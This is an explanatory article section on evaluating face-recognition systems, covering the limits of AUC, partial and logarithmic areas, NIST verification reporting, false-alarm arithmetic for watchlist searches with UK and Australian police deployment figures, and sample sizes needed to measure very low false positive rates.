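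I find the comparison across different kinds of biometric more persuasive than the reversal. Ahmed and Imtiaz measured an AUC of 0.979 for ArcFace, 0.978 for the fingerprint matcher SourceAFIS, and 0.975 for x-vector, an older speaker-recognition system. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, their TPRs were 92%, 86% and 45%. The three tests used different data, so the results can't be used to rank faces against fingerprints and voices. But a reader who knew only that a system's AUC was about 0.98 couldn't tell whether, at that FPR, it would miss one same-person pair in thirteen or more than half of them. A newer speaker system, ECAPA-TDNN, had an AUC that rounded to 1.000 and a TPR of 95%. Its AUC was only 0.024 higher than x-vector's, but its TPR was 49.5 percentage points higher.

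### Measuring only part of the area

One remedy is to keep the idea of an area but restrict it to the FPRs that matter. The partial AUC between FPRs a and b is

pAUC(a, b) = ∫ TPR(u) du, from a to b

The partial AUC over false positive rates from a to b can be at most b − a, so a perfect system scores 0.001 on the range from 0 to 0.001 and 0.01 on the range from 0 to 0.01. A raw partial AUC can't be interpreted without its range.

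Dividing by the width of the range fixes the scale. The normalised partial AUC,

pAUC(a, b) / (b − a)

is the average TPR between a and b. For FPRs below 0.001, it is 73% for system A and 85% for system B, which puts the better low-FPR system first. The result still depends on the upper limit. With b = 0.1, A comes out ahead, at 98% against 95%. The equal weighting also remains within the shorter range, where nine-tenths of the interval from 0 to 0.001 lies above 0.0001. That is why A's average of 73% is so far above the 23% it achieves at an FPR of 1 in a million.

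McClish proposed another scaling in 1989, which some software uses. A system that guesses at random has TPR = FPR, so its area from 0 to b is b²/2. The standardised partial AUC sets this value to 0.5 and the perfect area b to 1:

standardised pAUC = ½ × [1 + (pAUC(0, b) − b²/2) / (b − b²/2)]

Standardising makes the number look like an ordinary AUC, which is convenient but makes it easy to misread. With b = 0.001, system A has a standardised partial AUC of 0.865, although its average TPR in the range is only 73%. For a range this narrow, the standardised value is almost exactly halfway between the average TPR and 1. Two papers may therefore report very different "partial AUC" values for the same curve, and readers can't compare them unless each paper states its range and formula.

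### Giving every factor of ten the same weight

A different remedy is to calculate the area on a logarithmic FPR axis. Ahmed and Imtiaz define it as

log-FPR area = [∫ TPR(u) d(log₁₀ u), from a to b] / (log₁₀ b − log₁₀ a)

This is the average TPR, with each factor of ten in the FPR weighted equally. Replacing the TPR with the miss rate gives the average miss rate under the same weighting, for which lower is better.

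The lower limit a has to be above 0, and changing it can change which system ranks higher. Ahmed and Imtiaz used a range from 0.001 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, two-thirds of that range lies above an FPR of 0.01, and FaceNet again scored higher than ArcFace, by 0.960 to 0.955. System A also leads system B over that range, by 0.958 to 0.947, but if the range starts at 1 in a million, B leads by 0.87 to 0.73. A logarithmic area is useful only if its range covers the FPRs where the system will run and the test has enough different-person pairs to measure them.

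### Choosing a single point on the curve

The equal error rate (EER) doesn't require choosing a range. But it is 2.3% for system A and 4.3% for system B, so it leads anyone who needs a low FPR to the same wrong choice as the AUC. *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems* (Sugrim, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from outside face recognition. A developer who needs an FPR of 10% has a system that recognises people by their touchscreen gestures, with an EER of 19.8%. The developer considers replacing it with a system tested on signatures, which has an EER of 18.5%. The replacement has a slightly better EER, but at an FPR of 10% its TPR is 60%, compared with 80% for the current system.

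Sugrim and colleagues also reviewed 35 papers from 2016 to 2018 that proposed new ways to authenticate users. Only sixteen showed an ROC curve, and seven compared systems directly by a single number such as the EER. They recommend publishing the curve together with a histogram of the raw counts of scores for legitimate and illegitimate users. The histogram shows where the scores overlap and how many scores of each kind the test contained, neither of which the curve shows by itself.

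Speaker recognition often uses a detection cost, which combines the two error rates according to how common and how harmful the errors are. Ahmed and Imtiaz assumed that one comparison in a hundred involves the same person and that both errors are equally costly. Their measure then reduces to the lowest value, over all thresholds, of

miss rate + 99 × FPR

ArcFace did better, scoring 0.139 to FaceNet's 0.164 (lower is better). The weight of 99 keeps the best threshold at a low FPR. But the result depends on the assumed share of same-person comparisons and on how serious each type of error is assumed to be, and a passport gate and a police search would need different assumptions.

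The simplest measure is the miss rate at a fixed FPR. An operator can use it to estimate what share of rightful users the system will reject at that FPR on similar people and images. It has two main faults. The ranking of systems may change with the chosen FPR, and at a very low FPR the result depends on a handful of the highest different-person scores. Reporting the miss rate at several FPRs, along with the curve, addresses the first fault but not the second.

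The measures disagree about systems A and B as follows:

| Measure | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.987 | A |
| Equal error rate | 2.3% | 4.3% | A |
| Average TPR, FPR from 0 to 0.1 | 98% | 95% | A |
| Average TPR, FPR from 0 to 0.001 | 73% | 85% | B |
| Log-FPR area, 0.001 to 1 | 0.958 | 0.947 | A |
| Log-FPR area, 1 in a million to 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 | B |
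| Miss rate at an FPR of 1 in a million | 77% | 31% | B |

Whether a measure is an area or a single point matters less than which FPRs it covers.

### Where the AUC is useful

The AUC is still useful when a developer comparing versions of a network doesn't know where customers will set the threshold, or is working on a general method with no particular use in mind. If one curve is above another at every FPR, it also has the larger area, so the AUC ranks the two systems correctly for every use. The ranking can be wrong for some uses only if the curves cross.

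The AUC is also less sensitive to individual pairs than the TPR at a very low FPR. Suppose someone had mislabelled a photograph in the fifteen-score example, so that the highest different-person score was 0.95 instead of 0.66. The TPR with no false positives would drop from 60% to 0, while the AUC would drop from 0.94 to 0.88. With n different-person pairs, changing one of them can move the AUC by at most 1/n. A test with a thousand different-person pairs can give a usable AUC but cannot measure an FPR of 1 in a million. The AUC is therefore a reasonable choice for experiments on people, who can judge only a limited number of face pairs.

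Part of this stability is an effect of scale. For the fingerprint matcher, Ahmed and Imtiaz had only 1,400 same-person pairs and 14,400 different-person pairs. The 95% interval for its AUC ran from 0.975 to 0.980. The interval for its TPR at an FPR of 1 in 1,000 was nearly five times as wide, from 0.852 to 0.876. But an AUC of 0.978 is only 0.022 below a perfect score, and the interval's width is almost a quarter of that gap. The width of the TPR's interval is less than a fifth of the gap between the TPR and a perfect score. The narrower interval around the AUC therefore doesn't mean that the test can distinguish good systems more reliably by AUC than by TPR.

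The AUC also measures ranking, which might seem to suit searches whose candidates go to a human reviewer. A large gallery changes the problem, though. If the scores against N strangers are independent, the chance that the right person ranks first is

average of (1 − FPR(s))^N over all same-person scores s

With N = 1 this is the AUC. With 1,000 strangers in the gallery, system A ranks the right person first about 76% of the time and system B about 86%, even though A has the higher AUC. The right person ranks first only if their score beats every stranger's, so the low-FPR end of the curve again decides the result.

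### What the international standard asks for

Under ISO/IEC 19795-1, the standard for biometric testing, a report should include more than the DET curve. According to Ahmed and Imtiaz's summary, it should give error rates at stated operating points and an uncertainty interval for every value. It should also describe the data, the people and the test procedure, and state the number of people and comparisons. Images that the software could not process and people it could not enrol should be reported separately, so that these failures are not hidden in the other error rates. The standard doesn't recommend the AUC as a summary.

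Ahmed and Imtiaz turn these requirements into a checklist. They put the DET curve first, followed by the miss rate at the FPR where the system will run, and suggest FPRs between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The AUC and the EER may appear as supplementary figures. Many face-recognition tests use much lower FPRs, but the same format works at those rates if the test is large enough.

They may overstate how often biometric researchers lead with the AUC, since none of the fourteen works whose main measures they list uses it. The original FaceNet paper reports accuracy and the TPR at an FPR of 1 in 1,000, and the ArcFace paper reports accuracy and TPRs at FPRs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Speaker recognition researchers rely more on the EER and detection costs. In face recognition, the more common problem is probably that papers report accuracy alone or give a low-FPR result without a confidence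 interval.

### How NIST reports its one-to-one results

NIST's ongoing test of verification algorithms follows the operating-point approach. Developers submit software, and NIST runs it on images it keeps private, which makes it hard for developers to train on the test. NIST called it the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until July 2023, and it is now the one-to-one part of the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). By March 2023, it had received 702 submissions from 255 developers, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:1 Verification*.

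The main results are miss rates, and the default false positive rate (FPR) is 1 in a million. NIST sets the threshold separately for each algorithm and each set of images. Grother describes the FPR as an "instrument of security policy". Apple claims a rate of about 1 in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones.

Comparing miss rates at a fixed FPR is most useful for good algorithms. The VisionLabs and ASUSTek algorithms both missed under 0.5% of visa-photograph pairs at an FPR of 1 in 10,000, so both must have an AUC above 0.995. Their AUCs would therefore look nearly the same, even though one algorithm's miss rate was six times the other's.

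No single ranking covers every use, even at a fixed FPR. NIST has separate categories for mugshots, visa application portraits matched with border photographs, border photographs matched with one another, and images from unattended kiosks. Biometric Update reported that in NIST's March 2026 update, a new algorithm from the company ROC had the fourth-lowest miss rate on mugshots and the fifth-lowest between border photographs, but was fourteenth when the head in the visa photograph was turned at least 45 degrees. The differences can be larger lower in the table. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that one algorithm's positions in January 2026 ranged from 131st with kiosk images to 181st with turned heads.

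The differences between the leading algorithms have become small. In August, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that these algorithms were scoring increasingly alike on the established benchmarks, and that competition was moving to harder images and to differences between groups of people. In the September update, different algorithms again led on different benchmarks, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026). New participants in NIST's test of one-to-many searches must now first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one verification, as *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reported in October.

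NIST also publishes a report card for each algorithm. The card for an algorithm from the company KYB-AI, generated on 6 November (NIST, 2026), plots miss rates against FPRs for each set of images, next to the curves of several of the most accurate algorithms. Separate plots show how both error rates change with the threshold. For mugshots, NIST fixes the FPR at 1 in 100,000, using about 100 million different-person comparisons. When little time has passed between the two photographs, the most accurate algorithms miss fewer than one same-person pair in a thousand. With so few misses, NIST's uncertainty bands are wide, and small differences between the best algorithms may be due to chance.

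## How many false alarms does a given false positive rate produce?

An FPR is a rate per comparison of two different people, so the number of false positives depends on how many such comparisons a system makes. A phone might make a handful in its lifetime. A camera that checks 50,000 passers-by a day against a police watchlist of 10,000 people makes 500 million a day. At the same point on an ROC curve, the phone can therefore go years without a false positive while the camera produces hundreds of false alarms a day.

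### Verification: count the impostors

At a passport gate, a false positive can happen only when someone presents a passport that belongs to somebody else. Hence

expected false accepts = number of impostor attempts × FPR

A passport gate can make a false accept only when an impostor uses it, so the expected number of false accepts is the FPR multiplied by the number of impostors. Suppose a gate runs at an FPR of 1 in 10,000 and a million travellers use it in a year. If 100 of them are impostors, the expected number is 0.01 a year, or one a century. If 20,000 are impostors, it is two a year. It would be 100 only if every traveller were an impostor. The ROC curve gives the FPR but not the number of impostors, which border agencies can only estimate.

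The formula also assumes that impostors resemble the different-person pairs in the test, but someone who borrows a passport will probably pick one with a photo that looks like them. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a false match. If a thief tries to unlock a phone five times, and each try has an FPR of 1 in a million, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 5 in a million. It is probably lower, because each try compares the same two faces, so a thief who fails once will usually fail again.

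### Searching a gallery of N people

A one-to-many search gives each face many chances to match the wrong person. The usual measure is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches that return a match when the person is not in the gallery. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, write it as FPIR(N, T) because it depends on the number of people enrolled, N, and the threshold, T.

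If a search consists of N separate comparisons, the FPIR follows from the FPR in three steps:

1. One comparison with a stranger avoids a false positive with probability 1 − FPR.
2. If the comparisons are independent, all N avoid one with probability (1 − FPR)^N.
3. The search returns at least one false match in all other cases, so

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FPR)^N

With an FPR of 1 in a million, the formula gives:

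| People in the gallery, N | FPIR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.995% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 12 million | 99.999% |

When the gallery size N times the FPR is well below 1, the FPIR (the share of searches that return at least one false match) is almost equal to N × FPR, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles the false alarms. For larger galleries, the FPIR levels off near 100%, because a search with several false matches counts only once. At an FPR of 1 in a million, a search of 12 million people would return 12 false matches on average.

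Enlarging the gallery does not change the ROC curve for pairs. Friedman, Djanian and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, using artificial data and mugshots of about 13,000 people. Gallery size had no systematic effect on the curve, but larger galleries steadily reduced the share of searches that ranked the right person first. In one artificial data set, whose features were chosen to be only moderately informative, that share fell from about 58% with 1,000 people to under 15% with 64,000.

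### Where the independence assumption fails

The N comparisons in a search all use the same probe image, so they are not independent. A blurred face may score highly against many people in the gallery, while a sharp one matches nobody. False positives are then concentrated in a few searches, so the FPIR is lower than the formula predicts.

In an extreme case, one passer-by in 1,000 might have an FPR of 1 in 1,000 and everybody else an FPR of zero. The average would still be 1 in a million. Against a watchlist of 10,000, nearly all of the error-prone people would set off an alarm and nobody else would, so the FPIR would be 0.1%, about a tenth of the 0.995% in the table. Doubling the watchlist would make almost no difference, because nearly everyone who can set off a false alarm would already be doing so.

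The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) is guidance for British police forces that use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. It says that the number of people scanned greatly affects the number of false alerts, and that the size of the watchlist affects it less. Under the simple formula, the two matter equally at low FPRs. The clustering described above might explain the difference. Another possible reason is that watchlists vary less in size than crowds do.

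Other departures raise the FPIR. A gallery drawn from a real population contains relatives of the people who walk past, including twins, whereas a test on randomly chosen pairs contains hardly any. Many galleries hold several photographs of each person, and a video camera captures several frames of each face, so the system may make far more than N comparisons for a single passer-by. These extra comparisons are strongly correlated, so they add fewer false alarms than the same number of comparisons with new people would.

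Some search algorithms also do something other than N one-to-one comparisons, such as adjusting each score based on the others. Grother and colleagues mention this when they convert the other way, from FPIR to FPR. They searched 26.1 million images of 12 million people for 331,254 people who were not enrolled, which would take 8.6 trillion one-to-one comparisons. An FPIR of 0.25% means about 828 false positives, or an FPR of roughly 1 in 10 billion. They treat that FPR as meaningful only for algorithms that actually compare the images one by one.

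### A camera and 50,000 faces

Suppose the camera with the watchlist of 10,000 sees 50,000 people in a day, ten of whom are on the list. Suppose also that the system recognises 90% of listed people who pass, so that the TPR for the search is 90% and nine of the ten set off a correct alarm. The other 49,990 people can only set off false ones:

false alarms = 49,990 × FPIR

At an FPR of 1 in a million, the FPIR is 0.995% and the expected number of false alarms is 497. Officers would receive 506 alarms, nine of them correct.

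| FPR | FPIR | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 4,757 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.995% | 497 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.5 | 9 | 95% |

An FPR of 1 in a million may suit a phone lock, but it would make this camera close to useless because officers would stop 55 wrong people for every right one. The College of Policing advises keeping the FPIR at 0.1% or less in most situations. In this example, 50 of the 59 alarms from a system at that limit would still be false.

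The table overstates how well the stricter thresholds perform, because it holds the TPR at 90% throughout, while a higher threshold would also miss more of the people on the list. If the TPR fell to 50% at an FPR of 1 in 100 million, there would be five correct alarms and five false ones, so 50% of alarms would be correct instead of 64%. How far the TPR falls depends on the algorithm and the images.

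Large searches have the same problem. In the 2020 results of Grother and colleagues, with 12 million people enrolled, the two most accurate algorithms at an FPIR of 1 in 1,000 missed between 4% and 7% of enrolled people, and the other leading algorithms missed more than 10%. Miss rates rose quickly at low FPIRs because the highest scores between photos labelled as different people came from twins, lookalikes and people enrolled under two identities.

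### Bayes' rule and the rarity of targets

The last column of the table follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. A share π × TPR of all passers-by are on the list and set off a correct alarm, while a share (1 − π) × FPIR are not on it and set off a false one. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives

share correct = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPIR]

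With π = 10/50,000 = 0.0002, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPIR of 0.00995, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.00018 / (0.00018 + 0.00995), or 1.8%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value or precision.

The formula is easier to interpret as a ratio:

correct alarms / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPIR]

The second factor, which describes the system, is about 90 here, so someone on the list is about 90 times as likely to set off an alarm as someone who isn't. An alarm is therefore strong evidence by most standards. But the first factor is 1 to 4,999, because there are 4,999 unlisted people for every listed one. Multiplying the two gives one correct alarm for about every 55 false ones.

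The mix of same-person and different-person pairs does not affect an ROC curve, so the curve contains no information about π. This helps in comparing algorithms, because a test can include many more same-person pairs than a street would. But you cannot tell from the curve alone what share of alarms are correct. With the same software and threshold, at an FPR of 1 in a million, 65% of the alarms would be correct if 1,000 of the 50,000 people were on the watchlist, and none would be correct if nobody were.

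A passport gate has the same problem in reverse, because the rare person is the impostor and the alarm is a rejection. If 100 of a million travellers are impostors and the miss rate is 1%, the gate rejects nearly 10,000 rightful holders and almost all of the impostors. Only about 1% of the people it rejects are impostors.

### The British Transport Police trial

The British Transport Police began a trial of live facial recognition at London railway stations on 11 February 2026. According to the force's website, the software, NEC's NeoFace M40, compares faces on the station concourse with a watchlist of people who are wanted by the police or courts or are subject to court orders with conditions. After an alert, an officer compares the camera image with the person and decides whether to speak to them.

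By June the cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to a *Metro* report relayed by the campaign group Big Brother Watch in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). In August the force announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* that it would add Underground stations and continue until November. At the end of September, Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) put the total at more than 500,000 faces, still with only the one false match. The system had led directly to no arrests, and the trial had cost about £320,000.

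The trial had one false alert in about 500,000 faces, an error rate of about 0.0002% per face. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it was clearly far below the College of Policing's limit of 0.1%. Because this was the trial's only alert, the error rate per alert was 100%. A lower FPR could have removed the false alert without producing any correct ones.

The system may have produced no correct alerts because hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past, or because it failed to recognise those who did. If the TPR was 90% and the system judged each person independently, the chance of missing two out of two was only 1%, so probably no more than one or two listed people passed. If the TPR was 50%, perhaps because of poor lighting or turned heads, the chance of missing four out of four was 6%. Only a separate test can distinguish between these explanations, and the College of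 Policing recommends adding volunteers such as police staff to a special watchlist and counting how often the system recognises them as they walk past the camera.

A shortage of targets is the more likely explanation. The British Transport Police's *Frequently asked questions* state that the watchlist contains only custody images held by the force itself, which excludes anyone known only to other forces. Passengers also change constantly. Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a Russian account of the *Guardian*'s story, cites the biometrics expert Fraser Sampson as saying that many things have to be right, including the place, the time of day, the composition of the watchlist and the chance that the people on it will be there. The software controls none of these factors, and almost all of them affect π.

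In a trial from October 2025 to March 2026, London's Metropolitan Police ran cameras on lampposts at both ends of Croydon's high street. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that more than 470,000 people passed them and that police made 173 arrests. A police press release cited in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reported "just one false alert". The false alert rate per face was therefore almost the same as at the railway stations. But if each arrest followed its own correct alert, fewer than 1% of the Croydon alerts were false. This share differed from the stations' because of the number of correct alerts, which depends on who is on the list, who walks past and how many of them the system recognises.

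### Per face or per alert?

The Metropolitan Police publish a record of every deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Its rows for 6 January to 16 October add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts, or one false alert per 273,000 faces and one per 169 alerts. The threshold was 0.64 throughout, and the watchlists mostly held between 17,000 and 19,000 people.

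One deployment was close in size to the 50,000-person example. On 23 July, a system at Oxford Circus scanned an estimated 50,465 faces and compared them with a watchlist of 18,100 people. It produced 12 alerts. Officers confirmed 11 as correct, and the other is recorded as true but unconfirmed. With an FPR of 1 in a million, the formula would predict about 900 false alarms.

The Metropolitan Police's results are so much better because their effective FPR is far lower. One false alert per 273,000 faces, with about 18,000 comparisons per face, gives an FPR of roughly 1 in 5 billion, about 5,000 times lower than 1 in a million. This estimate is rough because it ignores repeated frames and assumes that the software compares each face with each entry separately. Targets were also more common than in the example. For every 50,000 faces, the system produced about 31 alerts that officers did not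 record as false, compared with nine correct alarms in the example.

Officers cannot confirm the identity of someone they do not stop, so some caution about these alerts is sensible. The record lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed and leaves a dozen or so unclassified. Even if all of these were wrong, false alerts would make up less than 3% of the total. At Oxford Circus, four of the twelve correct alerts led to an arrest and seven led to no action.

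In Britain, false alerts outnumbered true ones every year from 2017 to 2020, but true alerts have been in the majority every year since 2022, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*.

Public statements about accuracy mostly give the false alert rate per face scanned, which is always lower than the share of alerts that are false. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reported that the Metropolitan Police's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 gave a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces. POST, the research office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, reports 2,077 alerts for the same period, of which 2,067 were true. The ten false ones were 0.5% of all alerts, which is still a good result but well over a thousand times as high as 0.0003%. Officers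 need the larger figure to judge how likely an alert is to be wrong.

The gap also appears within single deployments. At Cricklewood on 3 August, the cameras scanned 3,500 faces and produced six alerts, one of them false. The Metropolitan Police record gives a false alert rate of 0.028%, or one in 3,500 faces, but 17% of the alerts were false. Such small false alert rates are also easy to misprint. For Uxbridge on 1 October, when there was one false alert among 12,308 faces, the record gives 0.00008%. The correct figure is 0.008%, and someone seems to have added a percent sign to the fraction 0.00008.

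Some statements leave out the total number of alerts. The London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) records a motion that called the technology "increasingly incredibly accurate", citing 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025. These figures give a rate of about one false alert per 250,000 faces, but they don't show what share of alerts were wrong.

Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts from 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial that ended in October 2026, an error rate of 0.00065%. The arithmetic is right, but Civil Liberties Australia disputes the method, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. Police also reported 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and ten people found for welfare checks. If each of these followed a separate correct alert, about 3%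 of the alerts that led to police contact were false.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Transport Police, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | about 500,000 | 1 of 1 |
| Metropolitan Police, Croydon pilot | over 470,000 | 1 | about 470,000 | under 1%, judging by arrests |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | about 300,000 | 10 of 2,077 (0.5%) |
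| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | about 4.65 million | 17 | about 273,000 | 17 of 2,878 (0.6%) |
| Western Australia Police, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | about 153,000 | about 3%, judging by outcomes |

A false alert rate per face can also be 0 because the system produced no alerts at all. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a UK government table on a trial at the port of Holyhead, lists an incorrect alert rate of 0 for three days in which a camera captured 2,038 faces and the system produced no alerts. Over that many faces, a system that gave one false alert per 273,000 faces would show the same rate more than 99% of the time, and a system that was unable to produce alerts would always show it.

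The rate per face matters to the public because it measures how likely the system is to flag someone who is not on the list. At one in 273,000, a person who walked past a camera on 250 days a year would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of a false alert that year. This is an average, and the risk is much higher for someone who looks like a person on the list, whom the system can wrongly flag repeatedly.

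If police used the cameras much more widely, false alerts would rise even if the error rate per face stayed the same. The British Transport Police put rail travel in Great Britain at more than three million journeys a day. Scanning one face per journey at the Metropolitan Police's 2026 false alert rate would produce about 11 false alerts a day, or 4,000 a year.

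## How low a false positive rate can a test measure?

The British Transport Police's single false alert in about 500,000 faces is consistent with a wide range of true rates. If each face was an independent trial, the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 20 million to 1 in 90,000. Laboratory tests make far more comparisons, but the rates they are used to measure are far lower, so they also produce too few false positives for a precise estimate.

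The official test for the IJB-C benchmark specifies 15,638,932 comparisons between different people. At an FPR of 1 in 10,000, about 1,560 of these comparisons score above the threshold. At 1 in a million, only 15 do, and because those few pairs determine the threshold, a handful of extra lookalikes in the benchmark would move it.

An error in the threshold also matters more at low FPRs. In the normal-score example with μ = 5 and σ = 1, the TPR at an FPR of 1 in a million is 60%. If the true FPR at the chosen threshold is half the intended rate, the TPR is 54%, and if it is double, the TPR is 65%. At an intended FPR of 1 in 100, the same errors give TPRs of 99.2% and 99.8%.

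### No errors, and thirty errors

Suppose a test makes n independent comparisons of different people and finds no false positives. If the true FPR is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. In *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, Iyer (2015) gives the example that 1,000 comparisons without a false positive show, with 95% confidence, that the FPR is at most 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced by 4.6, and for 99.9% by 6.9. The approximation works well for about 30 or more comparisons.

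LFW has 3,000 different-person pairs, so a result with no false positives shows only that the FPR is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes 3 million independent comparisons with no false positives. Even a system whose true FPR was 1 in 10 million would fail that test about a quarter of the time.

The rule of three gives an upper limit. To estimate the rate itself, a test needs some errors to count. The rule of 30, which George Doddington and colleagues put forward for NIST's speaker-recognition tests, requires at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. The number comes from the way counts vary. If a test produces k rare, independent errors on average, the count has a standard deviation of about √k, so for a relative margin r,

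k ≈ (z / r)²

where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. With r = 0.3 and 90% confidence, k is 30. A margin of 10% takes about 270 errors, and one of 50% takes 11. Computer vision researchers often settle for a "rule of ten", which leaves a margin of about 62% at 95% confidence.

The number of comparisons to plan for is 30 divided by the FPR. Dai and colleagues also calculate the fewest people needed to supply that many comparisons if the tester compares everyone with everyone else.

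| FPR | Comparisons needed with no errors | Comparisons needed for 30 errors | Fewest people for 30 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 776 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | 2,450 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 million | 7,747 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 million | 24,496 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3 billion | 77,461 |

The rule also applies to misses. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), which describes software for evaluating speaker recognition, reports sensible results when a test has at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at the operating point. If a system misses 0.1% of same-person pairs, a test needs 30,000 of those pairs to produce 30 misses.

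### Pairs that share a person

Both rules assume independent comparisons. According to the ISO/IEC standard, this means that no person can appear in more than one different-person pair, so 30,000 comparisons would require 60,000 people. Thirty million comparisons would require 60 million people. Testers therefore compare everyone with everyone, so in a test of 7,747 people each person appears in 7,746 pairs.

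This is a problem because some people are easier to confuse with strangers than others. Biometric researchers have long known this, and call people who falsely match unusually many others "wolves". Suppose one person in 1,000 is a wolf who matches one stranger in 2,000, and nobody else causes false positives. A test of 10,000 people, with one photograph each, has 50 million pairs. On average it includes ten wolves, who produce about five false positives each, or 50 in total, so the FPR is 1 in a million.

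A count of fifty independent false positives would have a standard deviation of about 7. Here it is about 17, because the total depends on how many wolves the tester happened to recruit. With six wolves the test would produce about 30 false positives, and with fourteen about 70.

Extra photographs of the same people would not help much, because the number of wolves would stay the same. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best practices in testing and reporting performance of biometric devices*, call the two rules over-optimistic for this reason. They point out that ten pairs of samples from each of a hundred people are not equivalent to one pair from each of a thousand, and they advise testers to recruit as many people as they can before collecting more samples from each. But they do not recommend restricting a test to independent pairs. In the example, that would leave 5,000 comparisons, far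 too few to measure a false positive rate near 1 in a million, whereas the 50 million overlapping comparisons still contain a lot of information.

### The variance and the effective number of comparisons

How much information they contain depends on the variance of the measured FPR. Let Y₁₂ be 1 if the system falsely matches person 1 with person 2 and 0 if it does not. For a test that compares every pair among G people, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give

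Var(measured FPR) = [2 / (G(G − 1))] × Var(Y₁₂) + [4(G − 2) / (G(G − 1))] × Cov(Y₁₂, Y₁₃)

There are G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so the first term is the variance that independent pairs would have. The second term arises because each pair shares a person with 2(G − 2) other pairs. The covariance, Cov(Y₁₂, Y₁₃), measures how much more often person 1 falsely matches both person 2 and person 3 than if the two matches were independent. When each person has one photograph, the covariance equals the variance of people's individual FPRs, so it is zero if everybody has the same FPR.

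Doubling the number of people cuts the first term to about a quarter but the second only to about half. Therefore, in a large enough test, the second term dominates unless the covariance is extremely small.

The effective number of comparisons is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

N_eff = FPR × (1 − FPR) / Var(measured FPR)

In the example with wolves, Var(Y₁₂) is about 10⁻⁶ and the covariance is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The first term is then 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the second is 10⁻¹³, five times as large. N_eff is about 8.3 million, so the 50 million comparisons are equivalent to a sixth as many independent ones, and the 50 false positives are equivalent to about eight independent ones.

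### How many comparisons IJB-C is worth

Before Dai and colleagues measured N_eff for IJB-C, researchers could choose between several ways of counting its comparisons. The official test has 15,638,932 different-person comparisons, which is just enough to measure an FPR of 1 in a million by the rule of ten. Counting each pair of its 3,531 people once gives 6,232,215 comparisons, which is not quite enough. A pessimistic convention, which Mansfield and Wayman also describe, allows only as many comparisons as there are people, and 3,531 is far too few.

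Dai and colleagues ran a public ArcFace network on the official test and estimated the variance by resampling the people 1,000 times.

| FPR | False positives observed | N_eff (95% interval) | Equivalent independent false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,563 | 1.21 million (0.93 to 1.74) | 121 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 156 | 1.54 million (1.08 to 2.65) | 15 |
| 1 in a million | 15 | 2.70 million (1.78 to 3.92) | 2.7 |

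None of the three conventions falls within the measured intervals. The effective number rises at stricter thresholds because few people have even one lookalike who scores that high, and fewer have two, so the covariance falls quickly. But the effective number rises more slowly than the FPR falls. IJB-C satisfies the rule of 30 at an FPR of 1 in 10,000 and the rule of ten at 1 in 100,000. It satisfies neither at 1 in a million, although researchers routinely publish results at that rate.

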